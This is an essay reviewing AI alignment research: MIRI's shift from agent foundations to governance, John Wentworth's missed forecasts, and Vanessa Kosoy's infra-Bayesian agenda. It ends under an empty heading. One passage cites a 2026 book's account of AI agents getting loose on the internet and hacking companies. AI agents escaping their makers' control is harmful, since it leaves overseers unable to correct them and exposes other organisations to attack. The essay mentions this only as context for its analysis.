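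Bourgon gave a practical argument for brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, which Soares had proposed as an alternative to building AGI from scratch. He said that regulators may have great difficulty telling when it has become safe to resume AI development, while the risks of these approaches are far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. He also noted that people at MIRI had different levels of hope in them.

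Readers of the update soon objected that uploading looks many decades away and superintelligence perhaps a few years, so the plan can't start without the long halt. They also noted that an enhanced or uploaded person might be dangerous. One reader imagined a kind human mind that ran for millions of subjective years and destroyed everyone else by accident. Another replied that such a mind would also be much better at avoiding mistakes. The proposal has some appeal as a way to use a halt, but it gives MIRI no reason to think a halt is achievable.

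### The end of the agent foundations team

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided to part ways, while praising the team for "some stellar work".

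Abram Demski described the same event less gently, writing that August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said the decision process, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had used up much of his research time that year. He had not yet secured funding, and had opened a Patreon account to take monthly payments from supporters. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on what he calls tiling agents, which concerns when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. This is close to the problem MIRI used to grade its progress on under the name Vingean reflection.

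Demski also disagreed with Soares's claim that secrecy improved the research. He had the impression that losing outside feedback slowed the work significantly. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

An adviser who had been helping the team look for a new legal home reported that most members could probably find one individually, but that they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another organisation took on some related work. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2024 that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, Vanessa Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism, while MIRI was moving away from mathematical work.

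One reader of the newsletter questioned this approach and asked why MIRI didn't sponsor research on the problems people would have to solve during a halt, since the point of a halt is to use the extra time. The reader added that even if enhanced humans did the final work, they would presumably want as much earlier research as possible. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including projects that would be useful only after a pause. He said MIRI's leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he personally thought the field did more good than harm.

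Bensinger's answer reveals more than the newsletter. If the "relevant timeframes" were the only problem, a successful halt would remove it, and MIRI, which was working for a halt, would have had reason to keep the team. So its leaders must also have doubted the research itself, or thought their money and attention were better used elsewhere. MIRI was probably not short of cash, since it had two years of reserves at the end of 2024. It did not cite any particular theorem or failed line of work as a reason.

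### Technical research in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 MIRI's website described alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities. That December, in its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI asked donors to support a communications team and a governance team, and mentioned near the end that it continued "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for "Research". That category is now mostly governance work, so anyone comparing the figure with older budgets would badly overestimate how much alignment research MIRI was doing.

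The research reported in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) consisted of six governance papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference, and in the autumn of 2026 the six latest posts on MIRI's updates page all dealt with policy, public communication or governance. Soares now puts his effort into politics too. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he said that the United States and China should treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. At least one person has moved the other way, a former manager of MIRI's communications team who left early in 2026 and now studies natural abstractions (high-level concepts that many different minds would form) with John Wentworth.

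In the comments on the fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, still defended the agent foundations team, calling it "a slam dunk at the time". He said that "the research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A donor had asked which projects succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Sabien replied that people at MIRI seemed to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimated a project's chance of working out. He did not list any of the estimates, so outsiders cannot compare them with what happened.

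### Does MIRI's failure tell us about the field?

Critics can accept everything MIRI says about its own research and still reject the fourth premise. Soares left open whether the 2017 programme failed through poor execution, and if it did, we can infer almost nothing about other groups from its failure. MIRI's unusual methods and secrecy also make it unrepresentative of alignment research. Wentworth, who knew MIRI's work well, was far more optimistic in 2021 and 2022.

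MIRI answers that its leaders judged the field by examining other researchers' work, not by inferring the field's failure from MIRI's own. They concluded that most of that work missed the problem. This is a fair answer, but it relies heavily on Soares's 2022 review, which made that case plan by plan.

Several of the people Soares reviewed replied, and they mostly disputed the sharp left turn. Richard Ngo gave Soares's general view a roughly 20 per cent chance of being right and wanted to know why Soares was so confident of it. Rohin Shah thought the sharp left turn unlikely and had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky expected it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote that his group proposed concrete algorithms and then searched for cases where they would fail. He didn't yet see the sharp left turn as the common cause of those failures. Wentworth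 corrected Soares's account of how Wentworth spent his time. Another reader complained that Soares had criticised imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what people had published.

One commenter supported Soares, and thought that the field had made very little progress in several years despite the talent and money coming in, and that researchers whose salaries depended on the work had trouble admitting it. But the review is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Soares rejected many of the plans for the same reason, so someone who doubts the sharp left turn can doubt most of his rejections at once.

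Later events have not settled whether alignment theory will be ready in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published the original book, recounts how AI agents got loose on the internet over the summer and hacked other companies. These incidents support MIRI's warning that capable systems will do things their makers did not intend. They provide much less evidence about whether alignment researchers are working on the right problems, or how fast they are solving them.

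### What would change the verdict

In none of these statements did MIRI name a theorem or an experiment that would lead it to reverse its verdict. Yudkowsky's miracle is unknown by definition. Soares came closest in his review, where he discussed the problem of building an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. This should be easier than giving an AI human values, because "diamond" is a much simpler concept, but he thought researchers had basically no idea how to do it. A convincing solution would presumably have impressed him.

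The diamond problem gives researchers a concrete goal, but nobody can safely run the test. Researchers would have to judge a proposed solution on paper, and their existing disagreements about the sharp left turn would lead them to disagree about whether the solution would survive it. One commenter also doubted that the test was fair, because researchers might learn to teach an AI human values in a way that does not work for simple goals like diamonds. They would then fail Soares's test despite having solved the problem that matters.

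MIRI will need such a test if its policy succeeds. Bourgon wanted a halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed". Somebody would eventually have to decide whether this had happened, and he expected regulators to find that decision difficult.

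## John Wentworth's yearly plan updates and the targets he set

John Wentworth has given readers much more to check than MIRI did for its 2017 programme. In *The Plan*, he gave rough dates for several results he expected and put his overall chance of success at better than even. He has since published four updates, so readers can compare the five posts to see which targets he met, missed, or stopped mentioning.

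The 2021 plan had two main steps. The first was to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and how they work. The second was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns what humans value and then pursues it. Wentworth thought this would probably work before AGI killed everyone, even though his median estimate for AGI was only ten to fifteen years away.

Wentworth expected the first step to depend mainly on understanding abstraction. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he explains the idea with a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, and each collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds. Soon the observer can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, volume and number of molecules. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a human, so both have reason to describe the gas with those three numbers.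 The numbers are a natural abstraction, and Wentworth wanted a general method for finding natural abstractions in any system.

In 2021 he called this method a "thermometer of abstraction", and in the 2023 version of *The Plan* he described how it might work. Researchers would train a neural network on some environment, pick out the structures inside it that correspond to natural abstractions in the environment, and translate them into a standard form that people can read. They could then check whether an AI has a concept of a tree, or of human values. Picking out the right structures would require a theorem about which parts of a trained network come to match its environment, and nobody has proved one.

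### Why Wentworth expected to outpace MIRI

Wentworth himself asked why he should move so much faster than MIRI, which had made slow progress on the theory of agents. He answered that MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions in slightly the wrong ways.

One of his examples was tiling agents, the problem of describing agents that make copies of themselves. Wentworth saw this as a starting point for a model of evolution. A theorist could begin with agents that copy themselves perfectly, allow small errors in the copies, work out how selection acts on them, and compare the result with how real organisms evolve. MIRI had instead framed the problem as proof systems that prove things about their successors, and Wentworth thought nobody would choose that framing to study evolution.

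Wentworth expected the general theory to be easier to find than MIRI's, because biology, economics and machine learning offer many agents to collect data on. He also expected it to be more useful, since it should apply to whatever kind of AI was developed. He still considered MIRI the best organisation at this sort of work, which was why he had singled it out.

This is a good reason to study agents in general, but we can't infer from it how fast the work will go. Wentworth based his main forecast, a paradigm in about five years, on his impression of the current rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the existing ideas were. Data from bacteria and neural networks speeds up work on a theory only if somebody can apply the theory to them.

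### The milestones and their outcomes

Between 2021 and 2024, Wentworth stated nine expectations specific enough to score. Where he gave a length of time, the due date in the table is that long after the end of the year in which he made the estimate.

| Milestone | Set | Due | Stated probability | Outcome by October 2026 | Did he report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works before AGI kills everyone | 2021 | When AGI arrives | Above 50% | Open, with his odds now below 50% | Yes, in 2022 and 2024 |
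| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions | 2021 | Mid-2022 | None | Missed | Yes, in 2022 |
| The field has a paradigm | 2021 | About end of 2026 | None | Very unlikely | Yes, in 2022 and 2024 |
| Wentworth has a workable paradigm, whoever else adopts it | 2021 | About end of 2026 | None | Open | No |
| Core theory finished | 2021, published 2022 | About end of 2024 | None | Missed | Only as on course, in 2022 |
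| Whole plan finished | 2021, published 2022 | About end of 2029 | None | Open, apparently far behind | Only as on course, in 2022 |
| The field works mainly on decoding neural networks' internal language | 2022 | End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 40% | Apparently did not happen | Only indirectly, in 2024 |
| An image tool that works well enough to sell | 2023 | None | None | Failed | Yes, in 2024 |
| A further 3–4x gain in productivity | 2024 | None | "very plausible" | Unknown | No |

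Three of Wentworth's nine predictions have passed their due dates: the algorithms, the core theory, and the field's move to decoding. None came true. He gave the move to decoding a 40 per cent chance, so that miss is consistent with his forecast. The other two predictions were too optimistic.

Wentworth has not said whether he worked out the core theory by his three-year mark, but what he wrote at the end of 2025 implies that he did not. He described natural latents, his main theoretical result, as the first core mathematical piece of a future theory, and wrote that he and his collaborator David Lorell still had to find the next foothold. If they did not yet know what the second piece looked like, they had not worked out the core. He had warned that theory and practice would overlap, so the three-year mark was never a sharp deadline, but he was still looking for the next foothold a year after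 it.

### A schedule published a year late

Wentworth's earliest target date was for the algorithms. In 2021 he hoped to have them ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and then to leave engineers to apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He now described the target as algorithms for simulated environments, a little narrower than his 2021 description, but he missed the target under both descriptions.

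He also explained where the time had gone. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he now called a mistake. He had spent much of the rest training newcomers, mostly in MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, and writing introductory arguments. He said he would now turn down most conferences and hoped to hand over most of the training. He handled this milestone better than the others, because he stated it beforehand, anyone could see whether he had met it, and when he missed it he said so and changed how he worked.

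In the same post, Wentworth said he had become slightly more optimistic. He said that in 2021 he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. The better-than-even odds he gave were more cautious, to allow for nasty surprises. After one year, he judged that he was on that schedule or a little ahead.

Wentworth published his eight-year forecast a year late, so it isn't evidence that his first year went well, though nothing suggests that he made it up afterwards. His judgement that he was on schedule was another gut feeling. He had missed the only dated target for 2022 that readers had seen. He said that his progress on theory had been surprisingly fast, but much of it was unpublished, including a proof that he described as "in need of a writeup".

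Wentworth's optimism also came from other researchers' work. He wrote that by early 2022 he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at roughly the same problem, which he called abstraction or ontology identification, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it experimentally. He took this as the first sign of a paradigm, and guessed with 40 per cent confidence that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic, that the two had discussed it in person, and that they had not caught up for a while. Outsiders therefore could not have seen part of the convergence on which he based his forecast.

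### Attempts to make the theory work

Wentworth holds that if a theory fails in practice, its author is still confused, so practical trials are the fairest test of his progress by his own standard. He has tried his theory, or earlier versions of it, on bacteria, a simulated grid world, image generators and fluids.

Wentworth's first test was on bacteria. Some years before 2023, he took a set of equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* steers through its surroundings and looked for a simple probabilistic model in them. Something like that should be there if a bacterium has beliefs about its environment. The equations for matching the model to the bacterium were linear, so he could run the test, but the problem was badly underspecified and the answer was extremely unstable. Wentworth concluded that his definition had left out some constraint that people rely on when they see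 a bacterium as an agent. One candidate was that the parts of the bacterium's model have to correspond to real things around it, which is again a question about abstraction.

In 2022 Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, and both attempts basically failed. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. This rule produces shapes that hold together and travel across the grid. People spot these shapes at once, so an algorithm for finding natural abstractions should presumably find them too.

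He got better results that year when he looked for "local" natural abstractions in a small neural network that generates images, and he reported that the method worked "quite well". He did not write up either experiment at the time. Two years later, in reply to a reader, he said the network had been trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell began the most ambitious trial. They wanted to build an image editor on top of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Users would change natural latents inside the network instead of pixels. If natural latents match human concepts, the picture should change the way a person would expect. For example, a head might turn while the rest of the picture stayed the same. If the editor worked, they planned to turn it into a simple product, because they could judge the theory by whether customers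 paid for it.

Wentworth and Lorell called their approach a speedrun. They always took the easiest and hackiest option, hoping that this would be enough to bridge the gap between theory and practice, or that they would at least learn something from failing. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well and they had learned little. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that they now considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

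They probably learned so little because of the shortcuts. If a careful implementation of a theory fails, there is some reason to blame the theory, but when a dozen hacks fail together, any of them could be at fault. The *E. coli* test was a clean test of a much simpler idea, and it showed Wentworth what kind of thing was missing.

Wentworth also told the reader who asked about the digits that the two image experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. His target in 2022 was to move anything in the picture in any natural way, while in 2024 he wanted to move one person's head. He had good reason to set a harder target, since an editor that moves things at random isn't useful. But someone who read only the yearly posts would see a success in 2022 and a failure in 2024, and wouldn't know that the results were about equally good.

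Later in 2024 the two spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate a fluid can't track every small movement, so they work out by hand which summary quantities to follow at each scale. If the theory could find the right summaries automatically, Wentworth expected it to make existing fluid simulators obsolete. This would be an excellent milestone because engineers with no interest in alignment could compare the new and old simulators for accuracy and how much computation they need, without relying on Wentworth's opinion. He set no date for it, though, and reported at the end of 2024 that the work had yielded nothing notable so far.

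None of the other trials produced a tool that somebody else uses either. In 2022 Wentworth reported that theory was progressing faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He warned that this pattern could be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality, though the difference was then too small to worry him. When a reader reminded him of the warning two years later, he answered that getting from theory to practice had since been about as hard as he expected. He was more worried about the opposite danger, that findings about current networks would not apply to future ones. That is a fair worry about other people's experiments, but it doesn't explain why his own theory had not yet worked on current networks.

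### Giving up on the field

Wentworth's largest retreat was from his forecast that the field of AI alignment would gain a paradigm within about five years. In 2021 he called this a "crucial load-bearing part" of his case for optimism, and in 2022 he thought it was happening early. He did not score the forecast in 2023, and on 26 December 2024 he declared the hope "basically dead" in a postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*.

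Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers resemble the drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagined two newcomers to show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After a few hundred such cases, Wentworth argued, most of the people left in the field are working on whatever is easy.

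Wentworth thought newcomers also turn back to an easier version of a problem when they glimpse the hard part and see no way to begin, then find a justification afterwards. He blamed much of this on recruitment. Many newcomers came through effective altruism student clubs, and he thought most lacked the technical skill to see a way into the hard problems. He proposed recruiting people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

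In complaining about others, Wentworth also reversed his own position. Two years earlier he had written that his version of the MATS programme saved participants at least three years. He now wrote that he had tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study.

The story of Alice and Bob is plausible, and it would apply in any field where nobody can measure the final goal. But it shows only that Bob's survival is no evidence that his work matters. Wentworth conceded that, on this model, the easy problems might be the right ones. To support the claim that they are the wrong ones, he referred readers to his own earlier posts and to Soares's 2022 review of other people's plans, and said he would not argue the point again.

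Some readers were angry. One reviewer wrote a year later that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that most of the post was him complaining that others don't share his taste for physics-style research. Another disliked the armchair psychology. A third found the account of flinching and the criticism of recruitment insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as a good example, called blanket dismissals of the field silly.

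One commenter suspected that theorists themselves were the ones streetlighting. Toy models are tractable and look rigorous, and a theorist can prove things about them for years without learning whether they describe any real AI. Wentworth's record gives this some support, since his theory has kept advancing while his practical trials have mostly failed.

In 2021 Wentworth sketched two ways the paradigm might arrive, both of which relied on new instruments. One was the abstraction thermometer, which he compared to the introduction of real thermometers into the study of heat. The other was a set of theorems about what training and evolution tend to produce, once researchers had tested them on real systems. By the end of 2024 nobody had a working abstraction thermometer, and Wentworth was the person building it. His postmortem left this out and attributed the missing paradigm to the incentives,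 nerve and ability of other researchers. Those may well have mattered, but fields often converge after somebody produces a tool that obviously works, and he had not yet produced one.

### A factor of three or four

Five days after the postmortem, Wentworth published his yearly update. He had lowered his estimate of the probability of a good outcome. He had no firm number but put it "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects.

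Wentworth also reported an estimate from earlier in the year that they needed to be roughly three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought that working with Lorell had already tripled his own productivity, and that they could plausibly make the further gain, which was about as large, with regular feedback from experiments.

Two years earlier, Wentworth had believed he was slightly ahead of schedule. Now two people would have to work three to four times faster to be on track. He did not say what deadline that assumed. If he meant the five years left on the eight-year schedule, they would need 15 to 20 years at their present pace. If he meant a decade, they would need 30 to 40.

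Wentworth's comments suggest one explanation for what changed in those two years. He told the reader who asked about the red flag that the practical work had gone about as expected, and he wrote that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020 for two people. If both statements are right, most of the shortfall must come from help he never got. The factor would then measure how much of the original plan he had been counting on others to do, starting with the engineers who were supposed to take over his algorithms in 2022. The eight-year estimate may also have been much too low from the start, and Wentworth has not said which explanation is right.

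Nobody can check the multiplier either, because progress on the theory of abstraction has no unit and the threefold gain from working with Lorell is Wentworth's own estimate. The condition he attached, regular feedback from experiments, is easier to judge because outsiders would see a working tool. When he wrote, the image editor had failed, the fluid project had produced nothing notable, and he and Lorell had started another project with an image generator, which he said they might write more about later.

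### The 2025 update

Wentworth published his latest update on 31 December 2025. In it, he gave no odds of success, set no dates, and did not return to the multiplier. He did not report a result from the image project or say that it had ended, and he did not mention fluid mechanics. A reader asked how his timelines had changed since the previous year and got no answer.

Most of the post is a description of what he and Lorell don't yet understand. They see two ways to approach natural abstraction. One starts from the physical world and asks what it is about a gas or a circuit that makes certain summaries the right ones. This had been their main focus for several years, and Wentworth listed what was missing:

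- Their theory covers which information a high-level description must carry, but has much less to offer on how to represent it. Most technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines, for example, and he would like to know whether every natural description can take that form.
- The theory may pick out the variables that belong in a law, such as pressure and volume, without giving the law that connects them.
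- They can't yet go in the other direction, from a high-level description to a realistic example of the small-scale details.

The other approach starts from minds. Researchers would train several different networks on images or video of the physical world and look for structures that turn up in all of them. Wentworth wrote that he understood this approach less well and called it wide open.

This is the most useful of the five posts as a guide to open problems, because each item is specific enough for a mathematician to start on. It's much less useful as a progress report. One commenter quoted the remark about the three- to fourfold gain and wrote that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was. The commenter admitted to not having followed the research closely since the summer of 2024, but readers in that position depend on the yearly update,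 which contained no answer to this concern.

Wentworth gave no new forecast, possibly because he had nothing to add. He described the work as very exploratory, and any number he attached to a search for an unknown idea would have been largely made up. But he still should have scored his old forecasts, and he could have said in one sentence what became of the image project.

### Praise for the habit and complaints about the targets

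Reviewers have praised the yearly posts. One wrote of the 2022 update that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they are optimistic about had been "sorely lacking". Another found the 2023 version useful for learning what people in agent foundations work on, and wished that everyone doing important work would publish something similar. The praise is fair, because Wentworth admitted a missed target, called one of his own projects a major mistake, and lowered his estimate of his odds of success, though no employer or journal required him to. Nobody could have compiled a table of his misses without the 2021 post.

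Most of the changes to Wentworth's targets are defensible, though he has been criticised for changing them or letting them lapse. In 2021 he planned to aim AI at human values. By 2022 a conversation with Yudkowsky had persuaded him to also take seriously corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. He decided to target whichever of the two an AI's own concepts turned out to express naturally, and explained the change at length. In 2023 he wrote that he does not try to make any particular plan happen, but looks for obstacles that many different plans run into. Similarly, someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 would have done well to get good at making and measuring prototypes, whatever design eventually succeeded. His main obstacle of this kind is understanding abstraction, which has been central to his work since 2021.

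Wentworth's lapses are harder to excuse. After 2022 he never mentioned the eight-year schedule again, and he never scored the 40 per cent guess. At the end of 2022 he planned a paper on his new proof and named the algorithms it implied as his immediate next step. A year later he mentioned neither. He probably had a good reason to drop them, because natural latents did not need the kind of graphical model the proof relied on, but readers had to work that out for themselves. His defence that plans are only predictions explains why he may change his approach, but it doesn't excuse these lapses, because a prediction about how long the work will take can be scored.

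Wentworth usually returns to a target when something dramatic has happened to it, such as a clear failure or a loss of hope, and stops mentioning the others. This is more honest than reporting only successes, and his readers have learned of his worst setbacks from him. But they can't tell whether he has abandoned a target he no longer mentions or is still pursuing it. He could fix this in an hour by listing his old forecasts with a line on each, as MIRI did for three years.

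Wentworth had not published a 2026 update by early October 2026, but his last three came out between 29 and 31 December. The next one will be due almost exactly when the five years he set for reaching a paradigm end. He has already conceded that the field as a whole won't have one by then. In 2021 he also expected to have a workable paradigm of his own by that time, even if nobody else adopted it, and he has not yet said whether he does.

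## Vanessa Kosoy and other theorists who report by open problem

Vanessa Kosoy publishes mathematical problems and occasionally notes which ones she or others have made progress on, whereas Wentworth set dates that readers could later compare with events. Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a status report with five key problems and eighteen numbered research directions.

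Kosoy's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least support the claim as well as cryptographers support their main conjectures. The proof would rest on assumptions, and the builders would still have to check that these hold in the real system. She points out that a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

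### What counts as a solution

Kosoy starts with a desideratum, a formal statement of what an agent should achieve, and only then looks for an algorithm. A full solution consists of the desideratum, a proof that some agent meets it, and the assumptions behind the proof. Her usual desideratum is a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses because it did not know its environment from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

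Here $\mu$ is the environment, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The first term is the best any policy could do in this environment. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent is learning. For example, with a regret of $10\sqrt{T}$, it loses an average of 1 point per step over the first 100 steps, but only 0.1 over the first 10,000.

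AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, does as well as possible on average over all computable worlds, but it may do badly in any particular one. Kosoy wants a guarantee of good performance for every world in some class, because people live in only one world and need the AI to work there.

This standard can be impossible to meet when there are traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't undo. Suppose that in one environment, button A leads to a good state forever and button B to a bad one, and in another the buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which of the two environments it is in can't guarantee low regret in both. A theorist has to assume there are no traps, add some source of prior knowledge, or accept a weaker guarantee.

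One commenter on the 2018 agenda thought Kosoy should give up this kind of guarantee. The commenter preferred to choose good prior beliefs and maximize expected utility, because humanity has to avoid nuclear war without trying it first. Kosoy replied that that approach would not explain why intelligence works in the actual world. An agent that thinks raising its left arm might send it to hell will never raise the arm, so it will never learn otherwise. They did not reach agreement. If the commenter is right, many of Kosoy's theorems address a question that matters less than she thinks.

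### How infra-Bayesianism works

An ordinary Bayesian agent relies on one of its hypotheses being true, but an agent like Emmy, who is inside a larger world, can't count on that. Learning theorists call this situation nonrealizable, and Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle it.

In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set $\Phi$ of possible environments, each of which assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe. The agent puts no probabilities on the members of the set. It picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value:

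$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

$U$ is the agent's utility. One can picture an opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, taking the minimum by always picking the member of the set that is worst for the agent.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two roads, and the short one crosses a bridge that may be shut. The robot earns these points:

| Policy | Bridge open | Bridge shut | Worst case |
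|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long road | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A Bayesian robot that gives each case a probability of one half expects 5 points from the short road and 3.5 from the long one, so it takes the short road. It would do the same at any probability of an open bridge above one third. The infra-Bayesian robot compares the worst cases, 0 and 3, and takes the long road.

Decision theorists knew worst-case rules like this long before Kosoy, but the approach becomes more interesting when the robot has to learn. Suppose it makes a delivery every day, and the bridge opens and shuts in a pattern too complicated for it to model. It can still hold two hypotheses. One is that any pattern is possible, which is true and guarantees 3 points a day. The other is that the bridge is always open, which would guarantee 10 a day. The robot takes the short road until it first finds the bridge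 shut, then takes the long road every day after that. If the bridge never shuts, the robot earns 10 every day. Otherwise it earns at least 3 on every day but one. It gets close to the best guarantee of whichever hypothesis is true, without modelling the pattern.

Kosoy's general definition replaces ordinary regret with the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]-\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\hat\pi}[U]$$

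A collection of hypotheses is learnable if a single learning method, with policy $\hat\pi$, makes this shortfall approach zero for every $\Phi$ in the collection as the agent gives more and more weight to the future.

The guarantee can be weak. If the bridge shuts every tenth day, a robot that knew this would average 9.3 points a day by switching roads. Unless "shut every tenth day" was among its hypotheses, the infra-Bayesian robot settles at 3.9 and still counts as having learned. A regret bound therefore guarantees more when the agent has many detailed hypotheses, and it is useful in practice only if a computer can run the method.

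MIRI praised the theory in 2020, and by 2023 Kosoy could list several of its results. One is a rule for updating beliefs that keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. She notes that it is equivalent to a rule the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described, so only the mathematical language is new.

A second result concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Ordinary learning theory handles such cases badly because the environment depends on what the agent would do. Kosoy and Appel showed how to represent them as infra-Bayesian hypotheses. In 2023, Kosoy did not see how to do the same with any rival approach to nonrealizability.

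The result closest to Kosoy's own standard was a regret bound for a kind of bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of options and its choices have no lasting consequences. She later presented this analysis as her master's thesis. The bound meets all three of her requirements but still does not cover agents that plan ahead.

### The 2018 problems five years later

Kosoy does not grade her problems, so the labels in this table rest on what she wrote about each.

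| Problem | 2018 | 2023 | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds too complex for the agent's hypotheses | Worst-case rule sketched | Partly solved by infra-Bayesianism | Broader regret bounds |
| Newcomb-like puzzles | Expected to dissolve once other problems were solved | Partly solved, no longer listed separately | None reported |
| An agent that is part of its world | Open | Partly solved, with a serious flaw | Proposed repair |
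| Traps | Partly solved with a human adviser | Open, adviser method dropped | Some work, full analysis pending |
| Limits on computing power | Open, to be tackled in stages | Open, now a key problem | Still "very much open" |
| Learning human values | Several ways to convey values to an AI | Recast as two more basic problems | Some results, one conjecture refuted |
| Interaction between agents | Mainly a test for other theories | Added as a subproblem | New approach |
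| Password guessing | Not listed | Added, open | Partial result found in existing literature |

She had not fully solved any of the large problems. The first row shows the clearest progress, because the 2018 agenda already contained the worst-case formula and the goal of finding regret bounds based on it.

Kosoy added the password problem to the list of open problems because it rules out a theorem one would naturally hope for, a regret bound that grows only modestly with the length of the environment's description. Finding it was progress in understanding, even though it lengthened the list. In the problem, an agent sits at a terminal and gets a reward only after typing a secret string of $n$ bits. The environment is simple, since $n$ bits plus a short program describe it completely, and every mistake can be undone. Yet the agent needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts, about a thousand for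 ten bits and a million for twenty. Kosoy's idea is to treat a random password as bad luck and judge the agent only on how well it learns the structured part of its environment.

The flaw in the third row belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which the agent has no privileged position. Its hypotheses are about which computations the universe runs, and the agent is one of these computations. The mathematics required a strange condition, which Kosoy called the monotonicity principle, that the agent never count the running of a computation as bad. The agent would therefore ignore a user who wanted some computation never to happen. She later called this by far the framework's biggest issue. In a note added to the 2023 text, she reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution", and a post in April 2025 presented a version without the condition.

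Kosoy was less forthcoming about a method she dropped. In 2018 her main answer to traps was delegative reinforcement learning, in which an AI hands control to a human adviser when it is unsure whether an action is safe. The proofs assume that the adviser avoids catastrophe. A reader asked why an adviser would do so without understanding the AI's plan, such as a plan to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the AI and the adviser could both keep a diary of their reasoning. The method is not among the eighteen directions she listed in 2023. She included a related idea, in which an agent starts from actions known to be safe and uses them to discover others, but did not explain what happened to the earlier method.

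She also changed her approach to human values. In 2018 she compared ways of conveying them to an AI, such as giving it rewards, describing the values in ordinary language, or letting it watch people act. By 2023 she had turned to more basic questions, including how an agent can value things it never observes and how to tell from a system's behaviour that it is an agent with particular goals. These questions bear on her proposed alignment protocol, physicalist superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the agents in it, identify which one is its user, infer what that user wants, and choose its policy accordingly. The protocol remained informal, and Kosoy said it was not the main reason for pursuing the agenda.

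### Results since the status report

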